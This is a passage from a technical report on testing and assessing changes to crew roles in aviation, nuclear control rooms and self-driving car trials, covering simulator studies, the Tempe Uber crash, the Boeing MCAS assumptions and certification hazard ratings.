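Suppose 18 pilots each fly the changed cockpit once and nobody crashes. If the chance of a crash on each flight were *p*, the chance of no crashes would be (1 − *p*)¹⁸. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 15%, so the result is compatible with a crash rate that no airline could accept. To rule out crash rates above 1 in 1,000 by the same 5% standard, the team would need about 3,000 flights without a crash.

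Errors are more common than crashes, but comparing error rates also takes many flights. If pilots choose a bad landing site on 5% of flights in the old cockpit and 10% in the new one, a team needs about 435 flights in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test. A trial with nine crews will probably miss it, so finding "no significant difference" is not evidence of equal safety. To claim equal safety, the team has to decide beforehand how much riskier the new cockpit may be, and fly enough flights to rule out a larger increase in risk.

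Small trials are much better at exposing problems. If one pilot in nine fails to notice that an airport has closed, designers know that this can happen, and a recording may show them why.

### One, two or one and a half pilots

Airlines fly large aircraft with two pilots, who share the work and check each other. Manufacturers have proposed two ways to fly with fewer pilots in the cockpit. In reduced-crew operations, one pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies alone, and in single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole flight alone. In 2012, NASA began a three-year programme of workshops, analyses and simulator trials to study these ideas. Walter Johnson describes the programme in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*.

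NASA's Langley Research Center and the US Federal Aviation Administration ran a trial to measure what pilots contribute to safety, by varying how many of them were in the cockpit. They ran it because accident statistics include the flights that pilots failed to save, but not those on which they prevented an accident. People who argue for replacing pilots often point to these statistics, which list the flight crew as a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues quote this figure in a paper on how crews dealt with a drive shaft failure.

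*An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, by Randall Bailey and colleagues (2017), compared crew configurations in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Eighteen airline crews flew with two pilots, a reduced crew or one pilot, in normal flight and with system failures. Workload was significantly higher with one pilot than with two, and the pilots rated safety and performance significantly lower. The pilots still overcame the failures in every configuration.

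A design team that measured only outcomes would have found no difference between the crews, but the ratings suggest that a single pilot had less spare capacity and would have coped less well with another problem. Bailey and colleagues tested the two-person cockpit of the time, so their results show how much new equipment would have to make up for, but not whether a cockpit designed for one pilot could do it.

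### An A350 with the captain out of the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a larger study after aircraft manufacturers approached it about both ideas. Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, assessed whether the version with a resting pilot, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations, would be as safe as flying with two pilots.

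In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) describe one of their trials, held in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews each flew two scenarios. The captain always left the cockpit, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. The researchers fixed the roles this way partly because a captain left alone might have made every decision without consulting anyone.

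In the first scenario, a passenger falls ill off the coast of Portugal. The cabin crew call the cockpit four times, reporting first a medical problem, then that the passenger is unconscious, then that the passenger is stable, and finally that the passenger has had a heart attack and the aircraft must land immediately. The pilot has to decide when to call the captain back. In the second scenario, one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems fails between Scotland and Iceland, and another fails just as the captain returns to the seat. The rules require the pilot to call the captain at the first failure.

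People think less clearly for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Captains therefore had to wait 15 minutes after the call before they touched the controls or took part in decisions, although they had not really slept and had spent their rest in a briefing room or the coffee bar.

| Typical rating | Passenger ill, captain not yet on duty | Passenger ill, captain on duty | Hydraulic failure, captain not yet on duty | Hydraulic failure, captain on duty |
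|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot's mental demand (0 to 10) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Flying pilot's awareness (higher is better) | 39.0 | 44.7 | 32.8 | 37.4 |
| Captain's awareness (higher is better) | 49.6 | 48.3 | 46.9 | 38.6 |

The researchers expected the work to get easier once the captain was back, but in the medical scenario the mental demand rose slightly. One likely reason is that the emergency had progressed by then. Five of the nine pilots did not call the captain until the heart attack, so the crew had to plan a diversion together as soon as he was back. The four who called earlier, because they expected to get busier, tended to have a lower workload. The ratings varied widely. During the hydraulic failure, two pilots rated the mental demand of flying alone at 10 and two rated it at 0.

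The trial included no flights in which both pilots stayed in the cockpit throughout, so we cannot tell how much of the workload came from one pilot being alone. Comparing the periods before and after the captain's return is a poor substitute, because they contain different parts of the emergency.

The diversion decisions are more informative. On eight of the 18 flights, the flying pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and the crew later changed four of those choices. One pilot had turned towards Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The crew discovered the mistake when they reviewed the options together, and diverted to Faro. Rutten and colleagues fairly treat this as an example of what can happen without a second pilot to check a decision. But according to their log, another crew's captain also chose Lisbon at first and missed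 a published notice about the airport. Two pilots can overlook a closed runway too, and the trial had no baseline to show how much less often they do so than one pilot alone.

According to the same log, captains often broke the 15-minute rule, using the aircraft's systems or joining in decisions too early on 11 of the 18 flights. These captains were wide awake, so the rule may have seemed even more pointless than it would after a real sleep. A captain woken by an emergency would have a better reason to wait, but also a strong reason to step in, since the captain is still responsible for the flight. The procedure itself created this authority-responsibility mismatch by barring the captain from taking part for 15 minutes.

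Calling for help in a simulator also lacks the consequences it has on a real flight, where waking the captain disrupts the rest schedule and may force a diversion. From the second crew onwards, the researchers asked pilots to take this into account, and some said afterwards that in reality they would probably have waited longer. Because the pilots who waited longest tended to have the most work, the trial may make single-handed flying look better than it would be.

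### Sleeping and staying awake

In another trial, in an Airbus A320 simulator, the resting pilots could actually sleep. According to EASA's summary, they slept for an average of 99 minutes during an uninterrupted 130-minute rest. The effects on their later fatigue were mixed. The pilots who stayed at the controls were more tired and more bored while alone than before or afterwards, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

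This trial compared how crews dealt with an engine fire after an interrupted rest and after a complete one. They performed equally well, although the workload seemed slightly higher after an interruption. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, though for less than three minutes. The trial therefore did not test the hardest moment, when the fire has started and the resting pilot is still asleep.

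Crews also said they found it difficult to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. They had no set procedure for briefing each other, so a better handover might help.

### Can automation replace the second pilot?

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, did a what-if analysis using evidence from both trials, a survey of pilots, interviews with manufacturers and earlier research. They started from a description of how two pilots handle 25 situations, from a radio call to a fire. For each one, they asked what would get worse without the resting pilot and looked for a system or procedure that could make up for it.

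| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Notices if the other pilot is ill or asleep | Sensors, a button to press regularly, visits by cabin crew | Sensors miss partial incapacity, and visits leave gaps |
| Checks decisions and actions | Automatic checks | They work only for predictable tasks |
| Shares the work in an emergency | Waking the resting pilot | Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes |
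| Takes over when the other leaves the seat | None, unless the rest is interrupted | Pilots need the toilet about every two hours, and a rest period may last two and a half |

The first row shows that a replacement can exist and still be inadequate. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. If a flight attendant checked on the pilot every 15 minutes instead, and the pilot could fall ill at any moment, the average wait until the next check would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long. The attendant may also miss a pilot who is awake but confused, and cargo flights have no attendants. Software could look for strange commands, but during a quiet cruise a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time.

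The rows also affect each other. Long periods alone make the flying pilot more likely to doze off, and nobody is in the next seat to notice. An analyst who examined fatigue and detection separately would underestimate the risk.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on an oxygen mask. Rutten and colleagues could not establish that this is feasible.

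European rules already allow one pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery, while the other flies, so the baseline is not always two alert pilots. Comparing the change only with two alert pilots overstates how radical it is. For several situations, Rutten and colleagues consider the risk similar to that of a nap today, except that the new rest periods would be longer. However, the flying pilot can reach across and wake a colleague napping in the seat, which is impossible if the colleague is asleep elsewhere.

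The researchers conclude that "an equivalent level of safety" to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". The main reasons are the difficulty of detecting incapacity, the lack of cross-checking, and sleep inertia. This is a weaker conclusion than finding that the change is dangerous. The manufacturers were responsible for providing the evidence, but they did not give the researchers details of several systems they plan to build, including those that would support the briefings and monitor the pilot. The researchers therefore could not take these systems into account.

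The study gives less attention to flying with one pilot from takeoff to landing. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, note that such flights are common in private and military aviation. This experience helps identify risks but transfers poorly to airliners, where passengers expect a much lower accident rate.

### How the industry and pilots responded

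EASA had already said in January 2025 that the cockpit would need changes before such operations could go ahead. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency concluded that more research and new technology were needed before it could recommend the idea. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) also attributes the pause to opposition from pilots' unions and says that Airbus was expected to continue its research.

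Pilots' organisations welcomed the result but drew different conclusions from it. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, considered the idea stalled "for the time being". In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots likewise said the study validated their concerns but was not a final verdict. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, went further in a paper for the assembly of the UN's aviation agency. It doubts that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level, and argues that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety.

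The study supports the more cautious reading. It found no adequate replacement for the second pilot's checks with current technology, but it did not test future systems, so it provides no evidence about their limits. Because pilots have jobs at stake and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, there is good reason to ask both for measurements. The most useful measurements would be how quickly a monitoring system detects a partly incapacitated pilot and how often it raises a false alarm.

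### Keeping aircraft apart from the ground or from the cockpit

When work moves between pilots and air traffic controllers, the new role holder may be in another place and have another employer. In 2010, Wing, Prevot and colleagues compared two ways of keeping aircraft a safe distance apart when there is much more traffic than today's methods can handle (*Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen*).

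In the ground-based version, software detects conflicts and sends most solutions straight to the aircraft, while a controller handles the exceptions. For instance, the software may send a small altitude change by itself but need approval for a change of 4,000 feet. In the airborne version, software on board proposes new routes and the pilot chooses one. The controller no longer separates these aircraft.

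Two NASA laboratories ran the trials with the same airspace, winds, flight plans and starting positions. Traffic was either 1.5 or 2 times a typical maximum at the time. The results below come from the half-hour runs. The counts of conflicts and losses of separation cover only aircraft and airspace that appeared in both trials.

| | Ground-based | Airborne |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 controllers | 48 pilots |
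| Conflicts detected | 92 | 319, in twice as many runs |
| Aircraft that came too close together | No cases | 6 cases |
| Judgement of safety | Controllers rated the operation safe 78% of the time | Pilots felt that safety was compromised on 11% of flights |

The six cases seem to favour ground-based control, but Wing and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers, and their analysis supports the warning. Faults in the simulation contributed to five of the six cases. Some computer-controlled aircraft broadcast the wrong target altitude, so pilots got 20 seconds' warning or less. The ground-based trial also had cases involving aircraft outside the shared set. In some of these, the controller was already solving a conflict when the software sent one of the aircraft on a new heading, and the controller could not stop it.

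The extra conflicts also came partly from the software. The airborne system added wider safety margins around climbing and descending aircraft, which accounted for about half of its 319 conflicts.

The workload results were clearer. The controllers' mental demand and time pressure rose significantly with the amount of traffic, whereas the pilots' workload did not. The pilots' workload rose when they had to reach a point at a set time, which made no significant difference to the controllers. The traffic result fits the two roles, since more traffic gives a controller more aircraft to look after, while each pilot still has only one. The controllers' "safe" judgements also fell, from 91% at the lower traffic level to 68% at the higher one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

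Wing and colleagues found no substantial differences between the concepts where they could compare them. They did not intend the results as a recommendation, with good reason. All the aircraft in each trial used the same method, nothing failed, and each pilot flew alone, without the colleague who would normally check a new route.

The main weakness for a what-if analysis is that work moved from the ground to the air at the same time as a person went from handling exceptions to approving every solution. If one version had been clearly safer, nobody could have said which change was responsible. A better design would test all four combinations of where the work is done (ground or air) and whether a person approves every solution.

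### Three operators for twelve reactors

In nuclear power, a company can use a trial to ask a regulator for permission to change a crew. NuScale Power designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. US staffing rules were not written for so many reactors in one room. NuScale first planned for six licensed operators, and later proposed three. It also wanted to do without the shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew diagnose accidents.

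The smaller crews worked through demanding scenarios in a control room simulator. Unlike the airliner trials, a validation like this needs pass-or-fail criteria that the company sets in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance separates these criteria from diagnostic measures, which help explain a result but do not decide it. Completing a vital action in time is a natural pass-or-fail criterion, while a workload score is often more useful for diagnosis. The commission accepted the three-person crew in 2021.

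The decision depends heavily on the design of the plant. NuScale's reactors are meant to shut down and cool themselves in the accidents they are designed for, without any action by the operators, so a crew of three has fewer urgent tasks than it would in an older plant. The trial also tested only whether the new crew was good enough, not whether it was as good as a crew of six, so the smaller crew could pass and still have less spare capacity than the one it replaces.

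### Did the models predict what happened?

The European researchers came closest to checking predictions about a role change in an airliner. Before the A350 trial, they listed the hazards they expected, and afterwards they compared that list with what the crews did.

They had expected that a separated crew would not build up a shared picture of the situation and that the flying pilot might decide alone, and both happened. They had also expected the returning captain to be less aware of the situation than the pilot who had stayed, but the captains rated their own awareness higher. Several said that the aircraft's status pages made it easy to catch up. These pages listed the failures clearly in the hydraulic scenario, but some crews suggested that a vaguer problem might have left the captain further behind. The captains may also have overrated themselves, though the crew that first headed for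 Lisbon gave itself very low scores, so the ratings carried some information.

These were expert judgements about what could go wrong, not numbers from a simulation. Nobody appears to have tested the predictions of the Schiphol simulation by IJtsma and colleagues in a later trial of the same change. Wing and colleagues did not set out to test such a prediction either. The best direct checks remain Goodman's computer game and the Wing delivery trial, neither of which involved a change of crew in an aircraft or a control room. In Goodman's game, a model predicted quite accurately how often people would leave a task to the machine. In the Wing delivery trial, the model greatly overestimated the pilots' workload.

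Researchers could do such a check with an existing kind of experiment. They could record when the Schiphol simulation predicts a controller will be busiest, put controllers through the same arrivals under two of the 25 allocations, and see whether delays and missed checks occur at those times.

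## Accidents and operating records after roles changed

When an organisation changes roles without trying both versions first, the earliest evidence of the effect may come from an accident. Investigators can recover details that a short simulator trial would miss, such as what a safety driver does after 73 trips around the same test route. But they study a case that went wrong and know how it ended, so a danger that looks obvious in their report may have been one of dozens of plausible worries beforehand.

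### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had added its own driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

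The driving system did all the driving on routes that ATG had mapped in advance. The safety driver had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

Two people shared this work until ATG merged their jobs in September and October 2017. One had sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while an "event tagger" in the passenger seat followed the car's path on a laptop and made notes. ATG told the NTSB that the new tablet made the notes simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The driver switched to the combined role on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

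A task list would show only that the note-taking had moved, but the NTSB concluded that this change also removed a second chance to spot a hazard and a reminder to the driver of her duties. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet as well.

On the night of the crash, she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

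| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans a path around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds back its brakes for one second | Looks up at about this time |
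| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the system reclassified the object, it discarded the record of its earlier positions, so it could not determine that Herzberg was crossing the road. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

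ATG built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over, but the system didn't signal to her that the pause had begun. If the braking the system was permitted to use could still prevent a collision after the pause, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

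The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever ATG's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With Volvo's system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

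With the Volvo system off and ATG's system holding back, preventing the crash depended on the driver. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. About 19 minutes earlier, the same driver had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. An alert could evidently get her attention while the show was playing, but the one before the crash came far too late.

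ATG had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such reviews caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. ATG retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos. ATG encouraged employees to report each other, so when it removed the person in the passenger seat, it probably also lost the employee best placed to see and report the driver's violations.

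### What an analyst could have found in 2017

Several of these dangers were visible in ATG's own plans and records.

| Danger | What ATG already had |
|---|---|
| The driver looks away to make notes | The design of the tablet |
| Nobody notices an inattentive driver | Cameras whose videos supervisors rarely watched, and a rule against phones that some drivers broke |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | Training exercises for this situation, and drivers who often met it |
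| No other system brakes | ATG's arrangement for switching off Volvo's braking |
| The alert comes too late | The braking limits and the one-second pause |

An analyst could have checked the last row with a short calculation. At 45 mph, the car travels about 20 metres per second. Within the limits the NTSB reports, ATG's system needed about 42 metres to stop, while a driver braking at full force needed about 22. The system sounded its emergency alert only when it could no longer stop in time, so an obstacle that stayed in the lane was already less than 42 metres away. The car covers the 20-metre difference in one second, so a driver who waited for the alert had at most a second to react, and usually less. The alert could therefore rarely help anyone who was not already watching the road.

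Some methods in earlier sections would have been better than others at finding the problem. A simulation with a perfect driver would have missed it, because such a driver would use the available two to four seconds to stop the car. A hazard analysis of command combinations would have included the case in which neither the driver nor the system brakes. Interdependence analysis would have listed the second person as someone who could make the monitoring more reliable, even though the driver could in principle do it alone.

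An analyst would have been much less likely to predict the changing classifications, or that they would coincide with a five-second look at a phone. The dangers in the table would also have been part of a much longer list that included fatigue, illness, software crashes and aggressive drivers. ATG had reasons for its choices. Needless hard braking can cause rear-end collisions, which were already the most common crashes in its records. Its cars had also travelled the route about 50,000 times, which may have made the arrangement seem safe.

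Fitting a method to the crash afterwards does not show that the method works. A fairer test would be to give analysts several companies' 2017 staffing plans, with the names and outcomes removed. If the analysts gave the same warning about every plan, a manager would learn little from their warning about ATG's.

### How other people's shortfalls reached the driver

The NTSB, which does not assign blame, found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It listed several contributing factors at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, including poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and inadequate measures against complacency. It also listed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

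The legal outcome was more one-sided. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber ATG was not criminally liable. The company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable when such systems cause harm. Their York responsibility models describe who is responsible for what, and in which sense.

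Ryan and colleagues model the crash in two diagrams, one showing everyone's roles beforehand and one showing the shortfalls that investigators found. The second helps readers follow a problem from one actor to the next. ATG's insufficient risk analysis affected the driving system's performance, the system warned the driver too late, and she lost time she needed to respond. ATG also underestimated automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that usually works, and so did too little to check that the driver was watching. Both chains end with the driver, and Ryan and colleagues argue that these shortfalls increased the burden of risk on her.

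This helps explain why replacing the driver with a more conscientious one would have left much of the danger in place. Another driver could have missed Herzberg while using the tablet as instructed, and would have received the same late alert. This does not excuse watching television at the wheel, and under the model the driver is still blameworthy for her monitoring.

The model is less helpful on the staffing change. Its table of findings has no row for the removal of the second person. The model also treats ATG as a single actor, because public documents do not name the people who made each decision, so it cannot distinguish a manager who wanted more cars on the road from an engineer who might have objected. Ryan and colleagues hesitate to hold ATG morally responsible for the poor risk analysis, because its staff were reportedly under pressure to deliver and discouraged from raising concerns.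 But some of that pressure presumably came from other people at ATG, whom a more detailed model would show separately.

In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) compared the NTSB's findings with a bow-tie analysis, a standard safety method that diagrams a hazard with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They found that the bow-tie did not specify several of the roles and causes involved. They made the comparison after the investigation, so it is better evidence of gaps in the bow-tie method than of what a newer method would have predicted.

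### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically adjusted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots now also had to recognise and correct any failure of MCAS, although it took over none of their existing tasks.

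MCAS acted when a single sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse its action with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

In September 2019, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* compared Boeing's assumptions about pilots with three flights on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and act immediately to relieve the force on their controls. It had also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches.

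| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Countered several movements, used the cutout switches, turned them back on, then used them again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements over about six minutes, but not the last few completely | All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Countered two movements, the first only partly, and apparently used the cutout switches but later turned them back on | All 157 people on board died |

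All three crews noticed that something was wrong and tried to correct it. The NTSB found that they responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It based this comparison on preliminary accident reports and said in its press release that it did not analyse the pilots' actions.

Boeing had tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabiliser and left out the faulty sensor that could cause it. On the real flights, that fault also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots had to find the right procedure among several that seemed to apply.

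The sensor fault therefore caused the automation to fail and made the failure harder to diagnose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor fails on one flight in 100,000 and pilots in a quiet simulator respond wrongly 1% of the time. Multiplying these gives one accident in ten million flights. If the extra alarms raise wrong responses to 30%, the accident rate rises thirtyfold, to about one in 330,000. A trial that started with the sensor fault could have revealed this effect and would have required only reprogramming the simulator.

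Hindsight distorts this case too. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with the regulator's guidance. A reviewer in 2016 could have pointed to a long history of safe flying with them. The first Lion Air crew used the cutout switches and landed, which seemed to confirm them. In such cases, it is more useful to look for what is new, which here was a function that could repeatedly move the stabiliser because of one bad sensor. Neogi and colleagues describe how aviation authorities later asked standards committees to address these human considerations.

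### Rescues that depend on unlisted work

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which brought together US authorities, industry and researchers, studied rescues as well as accidents. Its 2013 report covers 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, which were serious enough for a formal investigation but did not meet the definition of an accident.

Trained observers in the cockpit found that equipment malfunctions were a threat in about 20% of normal flights. Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents and a threat in over half of the major incidents, where the pilots dealt with them successfully. Neogi and colleagues cite the working group for their figures of 55% for these malfunctions and over 45% for malfunctions without a defined procedure.

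These percentages come from very few events. If 55% of 20 incidents involved a malfunction, that is 11 incidents, and 45% of those is about five. If the 45% refers to all 20 incidents, it is nine or ten. The working group selected events that involved the systems for managing an aircraft's flight path, and it warns that its figures do not show how often such events happen. The evidence shows that crews sometimes save an aircraft without a procedure, but it is not enough to estimate how many accidents would follow if crews could no longer do so.

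One of the working group's examples is a British Airways Boeing 777 that lost thrust in both engines shortly before landing at Heathrow in 2008. Nothing like it had happened before. The crew kept control, and the aircraft hit the ground with its wings level. Another example is the US Airways flight that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after hitting a flock of birds. Automation also helped that crew by keeping the wing from meeting the air at too steep an angle.

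A list of tasks to reassign would not include "land without engines", but it could include ordinary tasks that make such a landing possible. A pilot who regularly flies by hand gets practice, and one who follows the aircraft's position already knows which landing sites are close. If automation takes over both tasks, the pilot may still have the authority to intervene but lack the skill or knowledge to do it well.

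Pilots also contribute in more routine ways. The working group reports that some holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong and pilots have to check them. It also says that regulators sometimes accept less precise equipment because they assume pilots will compensate. For example, a pilot may confirm the aircraft's position on a map before takeoff instead of relying on an automatic update. A team that removed this check to save time could undermine the approval of equipment it had not changed. The team can find such connections by going through existing approvals and noting each place where they rely on a person.

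The same report gives reasons to automate, since it identified manual handling errors in over 60% of the accidents. It identified overconfidence in automation in roughly a quarter. A what-if analysis therefore has to count both the errors that a change would prevent and the rescues that people could no longer make. Suppose pilots cause two accidents in every million flights and prevent five others. Replacing them with a machine that never makes their errors but cannot perform their rescues would prevent the two accidents but allow the other five. Designers who had only accident reports would not know about those five, because, as the working group points out, few organisations collect data on what people do right.

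### Taking the last person out of the car

Some robotaxi companies now carry passengers with no safety driver in the car, while remote staff help vehicles that get stuck. This is a larger change than ATG's. A remote assistant can suggest a way around a blocked street but may not be watching when a pedestrian steps into the road, so the car has to handle such emergencies itself.

A company can use its record of safety-driver takeovers to estimate part of what it will lose by changing a role. ATG asked drivers to mark each takeover on a tablet as either "critical", meaning potentially hazardous, or a response to odd but harmless behaviour. The company could replay the critical cases in a simulator to see what the car would have done alone. The replays would not show the value of a colleague who says "watch out" or keeps the driver off the phone, because neither produces a takeover.

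Crash counts are harder to interpret. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, ATG's cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, a pedestrian vandalised it. In one of the remaining two, the car struck a bent post, and in the other, a safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. This counts as a crash, although the driver may have prevented a much worse one.

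The cars had driven too few miles for this record to give much warning of a fatal crash. If each of the 50,000 trips on the Tempe route covered the full 11.2 miles, the cars had driven about 560,000 miles there. Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, and a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to rule out a higher rate at the usual 5% significance level. The published totals also combine the periods before and after ATG removed the second person, so they cannot show whether incidents became more common afterward.

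Even a clear difference between two periods would not prove that staffing caused it. When ATG resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, changed how its own system tracked objects and braked, and installed a camera that alerted inattentive drivers. If crashes had fallen, nobody could have said how much the second person contributed. Robotaxi companies face the same problem if they remove safety drivers while updating the software or moving to easier streets.

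Predictions that a company publishes before a role changes are also useful, because outsiders can check them. When the NTSB wrote its report, developers could choose whether to send the federal road safety regulator a safety self-assessment, and the regulator did not publish evaluations of these assessments. The NTSB recommended that the regulator require them and check whether they included adequate monitoring of safety drivers. For a car without a driver, the assessment could state what the driver used to do, who or what will do it now, and how many critical takeovers the company expects the car to handle alone.

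The company could then remove drivers from a random half of its cars and run both halves with the same software on the same streets. Deaths would be too rare to compare, but hard braking and near misses might be common enough. The comparison would show only the combined effect of everything the drivers did, good and bad, so the company would also need the takeover records to find out which part of their work it had failed to replace.

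## Carrying the results into the safety assessment

An aviation authority must approve a new type of aircraft before it enters service, so the manufacturer cannot wait for operating records to show whether a new division of work is safe. Neogi and colleagues explain that the manufacturer must demonstrate that the aircraft complies with a negotiated set of rules. A what-if analysis can contribute to this demonstration if the people who write the safety assessment receive its results in a form they can use.

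### From functions to requirements

Manufacturers commonly follow two documents from the standards body SAE International. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers the accompanying safety assessment. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds recommendations on points that developers may find unclear.

The developers first define the functions, such as "provide the aircraft's position during landing". They then carry out a functional hazard assessment, starting with the whole aircraft and moving on to each system. As *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment* describes, experts fill in a table with the functions, the phases of flight, the ways each function can fail, the effects and the mitigations. They also state how they expect the crew to respond and rate the severity of each failure.

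The rating determines how rare the failure has to be. For large aeroplanes, the scale is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on rule 25.1309, which covers equipment failures.

| Severity | Typical effect on safety | Typical effect on the crew | Highest allowed probability per flight hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
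| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a few serious injuries or deaths | Too much work to perform tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 1 in a billion |

A single failure must not cause a catastrophic outcome. Design requirements follow from the ratings. For instance, if a false position could be catastrophic, the aircraft may need independent sensors, a comparison between them and an alert. Later assessments check whether the proposed design can meet these requirements, and then whether the finished aircraft does.

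Because the scale includes the crew's workload, a role change that gives the pilot much more to monitor during a failure can raise that failure's severity rating, even if the aircraft behaves as before. Taskload peaks in a simulation are therefore relevant to the rating, but experts still have to judge whether a peak is "significant" or "excessive".

The FAA recommends starting the hazard assessment early and updating it as the design develops. But Neogi and colleagues point out that nobody can begin without knowing the aircraft's functions, and these depend on whether and how its systems will team with a pilot. A design team seriously considering two allocations therefore needs a draft of the table for each.

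### The assumption of a pilot in charge

Neogi and colleagues argue that the rules and standards implicitly treat the aircraft as a tool used by one or more pilots who are responsible for flying it safely.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Where it assumes a pilot in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1309 | Equipment failures | The aircraft alerts the crew, and the crew takes corrective action |
| 25.1302 | Flight deck design | The crew operates predictable equipment and can intervene |
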